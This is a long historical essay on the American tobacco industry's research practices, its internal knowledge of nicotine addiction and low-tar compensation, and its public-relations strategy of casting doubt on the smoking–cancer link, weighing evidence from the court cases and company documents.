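Several people in the industry believed that the American companies had agreed to limit research of this kind. According to the US Department of Justice, the "gentlemen's agreement" was that any company that discovered how to make an essentially safe cigarette would share the method with the others, and that no company would experiment on live animals in its own American laboratories.

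The first part also meant that a company could not profit from making a safer product. In 1981 Frank Colby of Reynolds wrote that there was a "clear-cut agreement" to share such discoveries free of charge. He concluded that Reynolds had no incentive to pay for a proposed project on removing oxidants from smoke.

Philip Morris USA and the other defendants accepted that there was some evidence of an agreement to share discoveries. They said the companies had made that commitment openly to Wilbur Cohen, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, in May 1968, and had joined a government working group on less hazardous cigarettes. If so, it is hard to call the commitment secret, but this has no bearing on whether the companies had also agreed to avoid animal research.

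The defendants said that some individuals may have believed there was an agreement on animal research, but that the government had not proved one existed. They pointed out that companies had done biological research in their own laboratories and through contractors, at home and overseas. The government's own evidence supports this. Lorillard tested smoke on animals in-house in the early 1960s, Reynolds had a building for such work, and five companies paid for Gary Huber's animal studies at Harvard from 1972 to 1980.

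Companies did such research, but they may still have agreed not to. In 1968 Philip Morris's research director, Helmut Wakeham, argued for biological research partly on the ground that competitors were already doing it. In 1981 someone at Reynolds complained that Philip Morris had kept animal laboratories for at least three or four years in breach of the "alleged 'gentlemen's agreement'". The complaint suggests that this person believed there was an agreement, although the word "alleged" suggests some doubt. The chief executives most likely had a loose understanding that each company kept when it was convenient. By most accounts, Liggett never joined.

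American Tobacco had a legal reason to avoid animal research, with or without an agreement. In 1965 two of its research managers proposed a biological research programme, which would have been the first animal work in the company's own laboratories since the 1930s. An internal paper that August explained why this would be a legal mistake. The company's defence in court was that it studied tobacco and smoke, its own speciality, and left medical questions to independent scientists. Starting biological research would amount to claiming competence in that field. A jury could then ask why the company had not begun after the first studies of 1950, Wynder's mouse experiments in 1953, or any of the later reports, which the paper listed up to 1964. The programme would make the company's position "untenable". One of the two managers still very much wanted to do the research, but not if it would damage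 the company's legal position.

### The closing of Reynolds's biology laboratory

Reynolds set up its animal laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in the 1960s, and staff called it the Mouse House. Its best-known work was on emphysema, the destruction of the lungs' air sacs, rather than cancer. By 1969 its scientists had produced emphysema in rats that breathed smoke from up to 500 cigarettes. A report that Reynolds commissioned called this its most important work on smoking and health, because the researchers had come close to finding out how smoking causes the disease.

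In 1970 Reynolds shut the laboratory in one day and dismissed all 26 scientists without notice. The US Department of Justice maintained that Reynolds did this because the president of Philip Morris had complained, and that it destroyed years of research.

David Felton, a scientist at British American Tobacco, gave the background in a memo that September, having heard the story from Wakeham. Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, had told Wakeham that he could not do animal work because the heads of the American companies had tacitly agreed not to. Wakeham replied that Reynolds was already doing it. Cullman telephoned his counterpart at Reynolds, Alexander Galloway, who denied it. Wakeham said he had floor plans. Galloway then visited his own research department and found the claim substantially true, and a sudden reorganisation closed the biology section.

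If Felton's account is right, the president of Reynolds either did not know what his scientists were doing or lied about it to a competitor. Felton's account is the best evidence in the record that some kind of agreement existed. It also complicates the government's version, because it describes Cullman as checking a claim rather than demanding that Reynolds stop, and says he reluctantly allowed Philip Morris to do animal work as well. The timing suggests that the call led to the closure, but Felton was repeating what a rival company's scientist had told him.

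Teague, who wrote the 1953 survey, gave Reynolds's own explanation in November 1970. He wrote that the company had done short-term animal experiments "from time to time" and now had neither staff nor facilities for more. He attributed this to a consistent belief that independent scientists with industry-wide funding could best establish the facts. That is a respectable policy, but it doesn't explain why Reynolds built the laboratory or why it had to close in a day.

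### Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne

Philip Morris found another way to do animal research. In 1970 Wakeham recommended buying INBIFO, the Institut für Biologische Forschung in Cologne, because Germany was a place to do "things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Cullman liked the idea and thought that getting answers in Europe was "relatively lacking in risk and unattractive repercussions in this country". Another advantage, according to a company document, was that Philip Morris could stop experiments at will.

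After buying the INBIFO laboratory, Philip Morris tried to keep the related paperwork out of the United States. Robert Seligman, a research vice president, wrote in 1977 that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO". He wanted cigarette samples sent through Switzerland or, if that was inconvenient, to a dummy address in Cologne. Thomas Osdene, a senior Philip Morris scientist, left handwritten notes telling colleagues to ship documents to Cologne and send important letters to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. James Charles, another company scientist, testified in 1997 that Philip Morris evaluated INBIFO's reports and then sent them back, and agreed that it would probably have been easier to keep copies in a filing cabinet in Virginia.

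According to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, Philip Morris scientists tested possible additives on mice in inhalation and skin-painting studies from the late 1970s. In the 1980s they routinely tested the effects of smoke on cells and rodents at INBIFO and a second laboratory in Belgium. Ragnar Rylander, a professor and paid consultant to Philip Morris, also wrote to Osdene about rat experiments on sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of secondhand smoke. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* recounts that, at equal concentrations of particles, sidestream smoke damaged the rats' noses more than mainstream smoke, which the smoker draws in. The researchers estimated that they would need three times as much mainstream smoke to get similar reactions.

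The defendants cite the overseas research as evidence that they had no agreement to avoid biological research. But in 1980 someone at Philip Morris wrote that the industry had successfully defended itself in court by claiming to be "ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease" and to have no biological work going on in its laboratories. Philip Morris owned INBIFO, a biological research laboratory in Cologne, so it could make that claim only by leaving out the work done there.

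### What avoiding research suggests

Lawyers had steered scientists away from certain lines of research. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), an introduction to leaked papers from Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco, argues that if the companies had been unconvinced that smoking was harmful, they would have had no reason to fear that new research would help their opponents.

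The argument is appealing but too quick, because someone who is unconvinced may still think that a bad result is quite possible. Suppose that a study would be worth B to a company if it cleared cigarettes and would cost the company C if it incriminated them, and that the company puts the chance of an incriminating result at p. The study pays only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p) × B > p × C, which means p < B ÷ (B + C)

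If a bad result would hurt the company nine times as much as a good one would help it, the company should avoid the study whenever the chance of a bad result is above 10%. An executive who was 80% sure that cigarettes were safe would still reject the study. Avoiding the research is therefore inconsistent with near-certainty that cigarettes were harmless, but it doesn't show that anyone thought they were deadly.

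In 1964 British industry scientists recorded other reasons why Reynolds, American and Brown & Williamson objected to painting tar on mice. The companies thought that it implied an admission that tobacco was hazardous, which could hurt them in court. They also feared that hostile writers would portray them as more negligent than the British manufacturers. And they cited Clarence Cook Little's view that the method was scientifically unsound, although the CTR had paid for such work. A company that sincerely believed that mouse skin was a poor guide to human lungs could still expect the tumours to persuade a jury. American Tobacco's 1965 paper is even weaker evidence of what results the company expected, because its author worried about the legal effect of starting research, regardless of the results.

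The companies' secrecy about research is more revealing than their avoidance of it. In the formula above, C is the cost of a bad result that other people learn about, so a company that could keep its results private would have much less reason to avoid the research. Philip Morris did research privately in Cologne, as this would predict. Brown & Williamson, which helped pay for British American Tobacco's research, decided in 1986 to accept only half-page summaries twice a year, to reduce its chance of receiving "information useful to a plaintiff". Its lawyers reviewed each project and discouraged or blocked the delivery of anything they feared might help plaintiffs. To do that, they needed some idea of which results were likely to be damaging, and they would have had little to block if they had expected the research to clear cigarettes.

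## What did the companies know about nicotine, addiction and "light" cigarettes?

Nicotine is the main drug in tobacco, and people smoke largely to get it. Most of the cancer risk comes from other substances in the smoke, so a company could in principle sell nicotine with less of those substances. To do that, it needed to know how much nicotine smokers wanted and what they would do if a cigarette gave them less.

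### How nicotine keeps people smoking

Smoking carries nicotine to the brain faster than any other way of taking it, and smokers can adjust the dose with each puff. According to Fogarty's *Depending on Cigarettes, Counting on Science*, this speed and control make the drug much more addictive. The effect follows the puff so closely that it acts as a reinforcer, psychologists' term for anything that makes a person or animal more likely to repeat an action. When the nicotine wears off, a regular smoker may feel restless and irritable until the next cigarette. An ashtray, a beer or the company of other smokers can also set off a craving, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018).

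Most smokers want to stop and find it hard. In a 1986 survey described in the Surgeon General's *Tobacco Use as Drug Dependence* (1988), 65% of American smokers had seriously tried to quit at least once, and another 21% said they would try if there were an easy way. At least half of patients recovering from surgery for a smoking-related disease began smoking again in hospital or soon after leaving. The National Cancer Institute (2020) cites a 1992 estimate that only one smoker in three quits before age 65.

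### How the definition of addiction changed

The Surgeon General's 1964 report called smoking a "habituation". It copied its definitions from a 1957 World Health Organization (WHO) report, which had modelled addiction on alcohol and opiates. The Surgeon General's 1988 report used a different test for addiction.

| | Addiction (1957, used in 1964) | Habituation (1957, used in 1964) | Addiction (1988) |
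|---|---|---|---|
| Urge to take the drug | Overpowering | A desire, but not a compulsion | Highly controlled or compulsive use |
| Intoxication | Yes | No | Not required |
| Tolerance (needing larger doses) | Yes | No | Common, but not required |
| Physical dependence | Yes | No | Common, but not required |
| Drug's effect | Harms the user and society | Any harm is mainly to the user | Alters mood and reinforces use |

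Smoking fails the first test mainly because cigarettes don't intoxicate smokers, but it easily passes the 1988 test. Even in 1964, the committee warned that its label carried "no implication that the habit may be broken easily".

Mars and Ling (2008) examined how the committee came to choose the older definition. Maurice Seevers, a respected pharmacologist who chaired its subcommittee on addiction, had been a paid consultant to American Tobacco. He told the Surgeon General's office and gave up the consultancy while he served, but a company memo recorded that he "definitely would like to be re-employed by us" afterwards. Charles LeMaistre, another member, recalled in 2006 that the others had thought smoking addictive in the ordinary sense, but that Seevers persuaded them they could not depart from the WHO. Only a year or so before he made that argument, Seevers had written that the WHO's two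 terms were "beyond salvage".

Mars and Ling call this suggestive rather than conclusive. The American Cancer Society had nominated Seevers, and the committee had other reasons to avoid the word "addiction". Psychiatrists then generally linked addiction to serious personality defects, so using the word would have implied such defects in the 42% of Americans who smoked, including several committee members. The WHO replaced both "addiction" and "habituation" with "dependence" in 1964, but cigarette companies cited its abandoned "classic" definition for the next thirty years.

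### What British American Tobacco learned

In the early 1960s, British American Tobacco paid the Battelle research institute in Geneva to study nicotine's effects on the body in a project called Project Hippo. Sir Charles Ellis, a physicist who advised the company on science, told a company research conference in 1962 that smoking was a habit of addiction.

On 17 July 1963, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the company's American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, wrote the best-known internal statement about nicotine in a memo on the implications of the Hippo research and a new filter. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* quotes the memo: "Moreover, nicotine is addictive." Yeaman concluded that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug" that relieved stress. According to SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive*, he also proposed a new,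 "lavishly funded" research organisation to make the industry look concerned about lung disease.

Yeaman was a lawyer and may not have had a technical definition of addiction in mind. But he was drawing on research his parent company had commissioned, and he treated addiction as a settled fact on which to base a strategy.

The committee was then finishing its report without the Hippo research. Richard Hurt and Jack Henningfield, doctors and scientists who later testified against the industry, argued that company research might have changed the committee's conclusion about addiction. Mars and Ling are more doubtful, because evidence of tolerance and withdrawal would not have shown that smokers were intoxicated. The committee would still have learned that a cigarette manufacturer considered its customers addicted, though LeMaistre's recollection suggests that most members would not have been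 surprised.

Other work from these years treated nicotine as the most important part of the cigarette. In 1963 a Brown & Williamson researcher told British American Tobacco that sales patterns suggested nicotine level was probably linked to consumer acceptance. According to Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*, he added that the company was trying to breed tobacco with "any level of nicotine desired". British American Tobacco also designed a device called Ariel, in which burning tobacco heated an inner tube and vaporised the nicotine inside it. *Electronic Cigarettes and Youth in the United States* reports that the company obtained two patents for Ariel but never sold the device, perhaps because the design was imperfect or because it would have competed with ordinary cigarettes.

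*Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) examined papers from the two companies covering 1962 to 1984. Throughout that time, employees regarded nicotine as the drug that explained why people use tobacco, though officials wrote explicitly about addiction mainly in the early years. The papers contained little sign of research into nicotine's taste, which makes it hard to believe the companies valued it mainly as a flavouring.

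### Psychologists and rats at Philip Morris

At Philip Morris, the psychologist William Dunn led research into why people smoke. Several of his papers from 1969 appear in the Congressional Record (1995). They show that he was confident smokers wanted a drug effect but unsure what the effect was.

That autumn the company's directors heard a presentation that Dunn and his colleague F.J. Ryan had drafted. The speaker said that teenagers start smoking to look adult, but that this could not explain why people smoked for decades and would even put cigarettes ahead of food when both were scarce. The speaker attributed the lasting habit to "the pharmacological effect of smoke upon the body", but admitted to not knowing exactly why people smoke. Smokers often said that cigarettes relaxed them, yet the company's experiments had found that smoking increased muscle tension. In December Ryan proposed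 giving volunteers mild electric shocks to find out whether people smoke more under stress, which he said nobody had properly established.

Dunn's plans for 1969 also included an attempt to teach a rat to seek out smoke. The researchers would first reward the rat with food or by letting it avoid a shock, then see whether the effects of the smoke were enough to keep it inhaling. The project had no budget, and Dunn expected no firm result that year.

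Philip Morris returned to the idea with better methods in the early 1980s, when it employed the psychologist Victor DeNoble. He and his colleague Paul Mele ran a self-administration experiment, in which rats could press a lever to receive a small dose of nicotine through a tube in a vein. The rats pressed more often for nicotine than for a solution without it. Rats don't respond to advertising or peer pressure to smoke, so the drug itself must have been the reward.

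Scientists use this test to judge whether a drug is likely to be abused. It can't show how dependent human smokers become on nicotine, but a positive result meets one of the three criteria that the Surgeon General adopted in 1988. DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that Philip Morris had made him withdraw a paper on the experiments after a journal accepted it in 1983, and had closed his laboratory the next year. The company and its co-defendants later maintained that they had hidden nothing about nicotine that outsiders didn't already know. Outside researchers were already studying nicotine in animals, but the withdrawal kept them from learning that a cigarette company's own scientists had found nicotine reinforcing.

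Other manufacturers also wanted to know how much nicotine a cigarette needed. *The Role of Nicotine in Cigarette Design* quotes a 1972 Reynolds paper calling for research into the minimum that would give smokers "satisfaction", and a 1977 Lorillard estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 milligrams per cigarette. A 1991 Reynolds report described the firm as "basically in the nicotine business". The defendants replied that they had openly told the government that they considered nicotine when designing cigarettes, and that officials had often encouraged their efforts to change the ratio of tar to nicotine. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, but it also confirms that they knew how much nicotine mattered to their customers.

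### Compensation and low-tar cigarettes

From the late 1960s, American cigarettes had official tar and nicotine ratings based on a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) test in which a machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Many people understandably assumed that a cigarette with half the tar rating would put half as much tar in their lungs.

But people don't smoke like the machine. In nearly all the studies that the Surgeon General collected in 1988, smokers puffed more often than once a minute, and their puffs were usually larger than the machine's. When a cigarette gives them less nicotine, smokers may also take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, or smoke more cigarettes. Many low-tar cigarettes have small holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these open, but a smoker's fingers or lips can cover them. Researchers call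 all this compensation, and it matters for health because the extra smoke contains tar as well as nicotine.

Suppose someone smokes 20 cigarettes a day, each rated at 16 mg of tar and 1 mg of nicotine. For simplicity, assume they get exactly the rated amounts, which add up to 320 mg of tar and 20 mg of nicotine a day. The table shows what happens if they switch to one of two low-tar brands and still smoke 20 a day, but draw enough extra smoke from each cigarette to get 20 mg of nicotine again.

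| | Old brand | Low-tar brand A | Low-tar brand B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated tar per cigarette | 16 mg | 8 mg | 9 mg |
| Rated nicotine per cigarette | 1 mg | 0.6 mg | 0.5 mg |
| Daily tar without compensation | 320 mg | 160 mg | 180 mg |
| Extra smoke needed to restore nicotine | None | 67% | 100% |
| Daily tar with full compensation | 320 mg | 267 mg | 360 mg |

Brand A is sold as having half the tar of the old brand, but the smoker takes in only 17% less. Brand B is worse than the old brand because it contains more tar for each milligram of nicotine. D.E. Creighton, a researcher at British American Tobacco, wrote in a 1978 memo that most habitual smokers compensate when they switch to a weaker brand, and that they will take in more tar than before if the new brand has a higher ratio of tar to nicotine.

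The result depends on how much of the lost nicotine the smoker replaces. If the smoker replaced only half, brand A would still cut daily tar by a third.

By 1969, Philip Morris had tested whether smokers compensate when the strength of their cigarettes changes. About 150 smokers agreed to smoke only the cigarettes the company gave them for six weeks and to save the butts, so that chemists could work out their intake from the nicotine left in the filters. For two weeks everyone smoked cigarettes that delivered 20 mg of particles, which are mostly tar. Then the company switched half of the smokers to 25 mg and half to 15 mg without telling them. Intake at first rose in the 25 mg group and fell in the 15 mg group, but after two weeks on the new cigarettes, both groups had moved back towards their original levels. The account gives no figures for how far they moved, so it shows that people compensate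 but not that they do so completely.

In the same presentation, the directors heard about this study and another in which 2,500 smokers had saved their butts for a week. The second study showed that the FTC rating was a "very unreliable" guide to how much smoke a person took in. A 1974 Philip Morris document quoted by the journalist Alix Freedman nevertheless recommended keeping the FTC test because "It gives low ratings". A company spokesman said that the test was useful for comparing brands, a point the document also made. Freedman also reports that in 1984 a British American Tobacco research manager spoke of "designing products which aid smoker compensation". Such a design could earn a low rating from the machine while still giving smokers the nicotine they wanted.

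In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a federal appeals court described evidence that the companies had for some time understood compensation better than regulators or public-health experts did, while promoting low-tar brands to worried smokers. The court upheld a finding that this marketing was part of a fraud. Smokers could read the published research on cancer, but they had no way of knowing about Philip Morris's laboratory work on cigarette butts.

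### Was "addiction" a dispute about words?

Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants argued that their denials of addiction were true under an accepted definition. They said the Surgeon General had relabelled smoking an addiction in 1988 only by removing intoxication and other requirements from the definition. They quoted Henningfield, who helped write the 1988 report, as saying at the time that he would use "dependence" at scientific meetings but thought "addiction" worked better with the public. Neal Benowitz, another government expert who edited the report, accepted that smoking did not meet the classical definition and testified that the companies had never denied that quitting was hard. The defendants blamed "semantic imprecision" for private statements in which employees had called nicotine addictive.

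They were right that the definition had changed, partly for reasons of public communication, but the science had changed too. Researchers first identified specific binding sites for nicotine in the brain in 1980, and by 1988 they had evidence of how it acted there. "Semantic imprecision" also fairly describes some internal papers. When Yeaman called nicotine addictive, he almost certainly did not mean that smokers were intoxicated.

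The defence works only if listeners knew which definition of addiction the speaker was using. James Johnston of Reynolds mentioned intoxication when he denied to Congress in 1994 that nicotine was addictive, but other executives beside him said only that it was not addictive. Most smokers would have taken this to mean that they could stop without much difficulty. Company witnesses encouraged that impression. Sharon Boyse, a psychologist who worked for British American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson, agreed that quitting could be immensely difficult but compared it to giving up cakes and chocolate on a diet.

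Some denials also went beyond the word "addiction". Richard Carchman, a senior scientist at Philip Morris, testified that some smokers had a hard time quitting but that he did not know whether nicotine was the reason. No definition of addiction would settle that question. Thirty years earlier, in a 1969 presentation, the company's directors had heard that the habit depended on a drug effect. The presentation did not single out nicotine, so Carchman could have been sincere.

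The companies also had a legal reason to avoid the word "addiction". In 1980 Paul Knopick of the Tobacco Institute reported a warning from Philip Morris's legal advisers that addiction was "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have" in a lung-cancer case. The industry could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

Mars and Ling compared the testimony of eight expert witnesses, where possible before and after October 1999, when Philip Morris publicly changed its position. The four who testified for smokers kept the same view. Of the four company scientists, three had later transcripts, and all three had moved at least slightly towards accepting that nicotine was addictive or played a part in smoking. When a lawyer asked Carchman what had changed scientifically between 1994 and 2000, he answered, "Nothing." Donald DeBethizy of Reynolds attributed his shift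 to the definition "commonly used today", which the Surgeon General had been using since 1988. Three witnesses are a small sample, but it is more likely that they were following their employers.

### How Philip Morris later explained addiction

Elias and colleagues studied Philip Morris papers from the mid-1990s to 2006 and found that the company's scientists had real doubts about nicotine's role in smoking. A 1995 slide presentation described nicotine as only one of several causes of smoking, alongside biological, psychological and social ones. A 1996 internal position paper pointed out that nicotine-replacement products often failed and that some people smoked regularly without becoming addicted. It concluded that calling nicotine addictive might be good public health but "does not appear to be good science".

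Philip Morris kept studying addiction after it changed its public position. In 2000 it formed an Addiction Consensus Group of pharmacologists and psychologists, who preferred the phrase "smoking behavior" and concluded that nicotine was not its sole cause. The group was interested in "chippers", people who smoke a few cigarettes on most days for years without becoming dependent. Philip Morris scientists later estimated that up to a quarter of smokers fitted this description. In 2005 a second group told senior managers that nicotine by itself could make between 2% and 50% of users dependent. It also accepted the medical consensus that smoking is addictive.

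Elias and colleagues read too much into the 2005 estimate when they take it to mean that nicotine was not the main driver of compulsive use for 50 to 98% of tobacco users. The scientists who made the estimate were judging how many people nicotine could make dependent, and some of the remaining users may not have smoked compulsively at all. The range is also so wide that the scientists evidently had little idea of the true figure.

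These papers are the best evidence that some of the company's doubts were sincere. Many independent researchers also think that surroundings and habit matter at least as much as nicotine. But the 1990s papers were written when Philip Morris was already facing lawsuits over addiction, perhaps with the expectation that lawyers would read them. The papers also don't support the old denials very well, since a habit with several causes can still be an addiction.

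Philip Morris changed its public position on addiction when its legal interests changed. In October 1997 it told the Senate that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". In 1999, weeks after the federal government sued it for fraud, it acknowledged on its website that there was overwhelming evidence that smoking is addictive in the common sense of the word, and in 2000 it said that it agreed. This admission helped it to argue that it had warned its customers and would not commit fraud in future. Philip Morris and its successor companies later stressed how addictive nicotine was when they promoted new products for smokers who could not quit. Elias and colleagues conclude that this message was as opportunistic as the earlier denial, because it left out the social causes that the company's own scientists had emphasised, including cigarette advertising.

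## What did the companies tell the public, and how did they produce doubt?

The cigarette companies began a publicity campaign in December 1953, and their denials of addiction came late in it. They mostly told the public that the case against smoking was unproven and that they were paying scientists to settle the matter. They seldom claimed to have shown that smoking was safe. Many of their statements were true or nearly true, which made them hard to rebut.

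### The Plaza Hotel meeting

On 15 December 1953 the heads of the major American cigarette companies, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and enlisted the publicity firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes two memos that the firm wrote that month. In one, the firm reported that the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In the other, dated 24 December, it called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health".

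According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's founder, John Hill, persuaded the executives that it would be better to support science than to shun it. He did not recommend a flat denial, which few people would have believed from a cigarette company. Part of the plan was to amplify the scientists who doubted the link. Such scientists did exist in 1953, but the industry could make them more prominent than their numbers deserved.

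Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, took a similar view in a memo he wrote on the day of the Plaza meeting, which *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* quotes. He wrote that cancer research could be "only half an answer", and that the other half was public relations, which he called "basically a selling tool". He expected one of the hardest problems to be "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop". This worry suggests that he wasn't certain cigarettes were harmless, but he may simply not have known what the research would find. After retiring from Brown & Williamson, he became the first chairman of the TIRC in 1954.

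Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants later pointed out that Brandt had conceded under cross-examination that the companies' key decision in December 1953 was "to do good science, independent science". In his written testimony, however, he maintained that the committee's science was always subservient to its publicity. Both could be true, because Hill's plan needed reputable scientists to make the reassurance credible.

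Before the Plaza meeting, many researchers had urged the companies to give their money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that the public would trust only an outside assessment. The companies set up their own committee instead. According to Brandt, Hill & Knowlton executives and industry scientists chose its scientific director. Its executive director, W.T. Hoyt, came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background.

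### The Frank Statement

The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in 448 newspapers by PBS's count. *TIRC Announced*, citing papers from a later Florida lawsuit, puts the intended audience at 43 million people, more than a quarter of the American population. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement.

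The companies began the advertisement by acknowledging that doctors of professional standing had carried out the mouse experiments. They then listed four points that they attributed to unnamed "distinguished authorities".

| What the authorities supposedly pointed out | How the claim stood in January 1954 |
|---|---|
| Research indicates many possible causes of lung cancer | True, but smoking could still be one of them, and the largest |
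| The authorities do not agree on what the cause is | True, though it suggests that there is only one cause to find |
| There is no proof that smoking is one of the causes | Defensible on a strict standard of proof |
| The statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life | Unsupported, since nobody had found another common habit with a link this strong |

The third claim matters most, and it depends on what "proof" means. In September 1953 Joseph Garland, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, had discussed Doll and Hill's latest results and thought the association strong enough "to be considered proof within the everyday meaning of the word". A scientist who wanted experiments could honestly have said that there was no proof, but most newspaper readers, who presumably used the word in its everyday sense, would have understood something more reassuring.

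The companies also appealed to history. In their advertisement, as printed in the Salem, Oregon, Statesman (1954), they said tobacco had given people "solace, relaxation, and enjoyment" for more than 300 years. They added that critics had blamed it for practically every disease, and that "one by one these charges have been abandoned for lack of evidence". This is a poor argument, because earlier critics had mostly been guessing, while Doll and Hill had interviewed more than a thousand patients.

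In the advertisement, the companies pledged to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", to put a nationally respected scientist in charge, and to appoint an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the industry. They also said that they put public health above every other concern in their business, and promised always to cooperate closely with those who protected it. The research pledges were specific, and the companies could later show that they had set up what they described. Their record on the broader promises was worse. By 1962, a chemist at Reynolds, one of the signatories, was complaining that the company withheld data on smoke.

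Some readers were suspicious from the start. *Campaign to Clear Smoking Controlled by Wrong Group*, a newspaper comment published the following week, conceded that the advertisement, "if taken at face value", showed the industry being open. But the headline suggests that the writer objected to who was running the campaign.

The committee soon went further than the advertisement had. In the press release announcing his appointment, Hartnett said there was "no conclusive scientific proof of a link between smoking and cancer". A link is a much weaker claim than a cause, and even Fisher would accept that a statistical link existed. Changing "cause" to "link" therefore made a debatable statement false on any ordinary reading.

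### What the strategists wrote to each other

The Surgeon General's committee published its report on 11 January 1964, and George Weissman, a senior Philip Morris executive, wrote a memo about it on 29 January. SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* reproduces parts of the memo. Weissman wanted the industry to offer answers that would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". He also thought someone should encourage cartoonists and television gag writers to treat the subject lightly, though not in the industry's name.

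A weak argument can still be a useful crutch. A smoker who finds it hard to stop needs only some reason to think that the harm of smoking is an open question. The industry could give him one with much weaker evidence than it would have needed to change a scientist's mind.

Weissman also proposed taking the lead in obtaining a mild federal labelling law before the states passed their own. In 1965, Congress passed a labelling act that required packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous" and prevented states from requiring different warnings.

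The most famous sentence in the industry's files, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson paper, though people often credit it to Reynolds. *Smoking and Health Proposal* described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and also as a way of establishing a controversy.

Philip Morris USA and the other defendants complained that the government had left out the rest of the passage, in which the author hoped that a controversy would give the company an opportunity to "put across the real facts about smoking and health". He called truth "our message" because it could "withstand a conflict and sustain a controversy". If the company kept to well-documented facts, he wrote, it could dominate the argument and act with "the confidence of justifiable self-interest".

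The omitted lines do help the defence. Their author didn't recommend lying, and he may well have thought that the facts favoured cigarettes. But he valued truth because it would keep a controversy going, and choosing true statements for that purpose is strategic doubt, whatever the speaker believes. He also admitted that the company could go no further than doubt, because it had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for people.

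In a memo of 1 May 1972, quoted by SourceWatch, the Tobacco Institute public relations specialist Fred Panzer described the industry's strategy to the institute's president, Horace Kornegay. Panzer wrote that the industry had relied on a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years, which included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He wrote that the industry had also defended the public's right to smoke without urging anyone to start, and had encouraged objective research.

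Panzer wrote because he thought the strategy was no longer enough. It had worked in the courts, where the industry had not lost a case, and it had slowed legislation, but public opinion was getting worse. He wanted to give people something more definite to believe. One suggestion was Fisher's theory that smokers might differ from other people in their constitution. Thirteen years earlier, Cornfield and his colleagues had shown how strong such a difference would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Panzer also suggested that many factors combined to cause the diseases linked to smoking. He evidently judged these ideas by whether the public would be receptive to them.

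The companies then extended the arrangement abroad. In 1976 Tony Garrett, the chairman of Britain's Imperial Tobacco, proposed a common defence under the code name Operation Berkshire. He worried that countries or companies would be "picked off one by one". If one manufacturer admitted that smoking caused disease, lawyers and legislators everywhere could quote the admission against the others. In June 1977 the heads of seven large companies met in secret at Shockerwick House, an English country house. They agreed not to make any such admission, and formed an international committee, later called INFOTAB, to give national trade associations a common position.

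This agreement makes later company statements harder to interpret. If a company's managers had privately changed their minds about cancer, they would still have had to break with six competitors to say so. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence of what its managers thought.

### The 1979 press release

The Tobacco Institute's 1979 press release was misleading even though it contained few claims. The Institute maintained that the case on lung cancer "has not been scientifically proven" because basic questions remained unanswered.

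Most people who hear that something is unproven take it to mean that there is serious doubt about it. In that sense, the claim that smoking was not "scientifically proven" to cause lung cancer was false, and had been since 1964 at the latest. The claim was true if proof required scientists to trace every step from smoke to tumour. It was also true, and always would be, if proof required a controlled experiment on people.

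The statement about unanswered questions was true on any reading. Scientists knew that smoking was a cause of these cancers, but they did not know exactly which chemicals were responsible or why most heavy smokers never got one.

The institute was wrong to treat unanswered questions about smoking and lung cancer as a reason to call the link unproven. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody worked out how it relieves pain until the early 1970s. In 1960 a spokesman could truthfully have said that basic questions about aspirin remained unanswered. If he had concluded that its effect on headaches was unproven, people would have seen the mistake, because they had taken aspirin and felt better. Smokers couldn't check the institute's claim against their own experience in the same way, because most of the smokers they knew had not developed lung cancer.

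People also assume that a speaker mentions whatever is most relevant, so a reader told only that questions remain will suppose that those questions are the important ones. The institute left out that smokers had roughly ten times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers, that the risk rose with the amount smoked, and that it fell after quitting. Correcting the impression takes a paragraph on causes and mechanisms, which is hard to fit in a newspaper story that gives each side one sentence.

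### The Council for Tobacco Research

The companies' best evidence of good faith is the research they funded. According to Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants, the CTR and its predecessor gave over $300 million to nearly 1,200 scientists between 1954 and 1999, through 1,335 grants that led to at least 6,400 publications, mostly in peer-reviewed journals. The defendants said that no grantee had ever complained of interference, that some grantees had reported links between smoking and disease, and that the Surgeon General's reports and a 1996 government document on tobacco regulation had cited the work hundreds of times.

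That is a substantial body of science, but the funding was modest for an industry of this size. Before adjusting for inflation, $300 million over 45 years is about what the American companies spent on advertising and promotion in one month of 1991.

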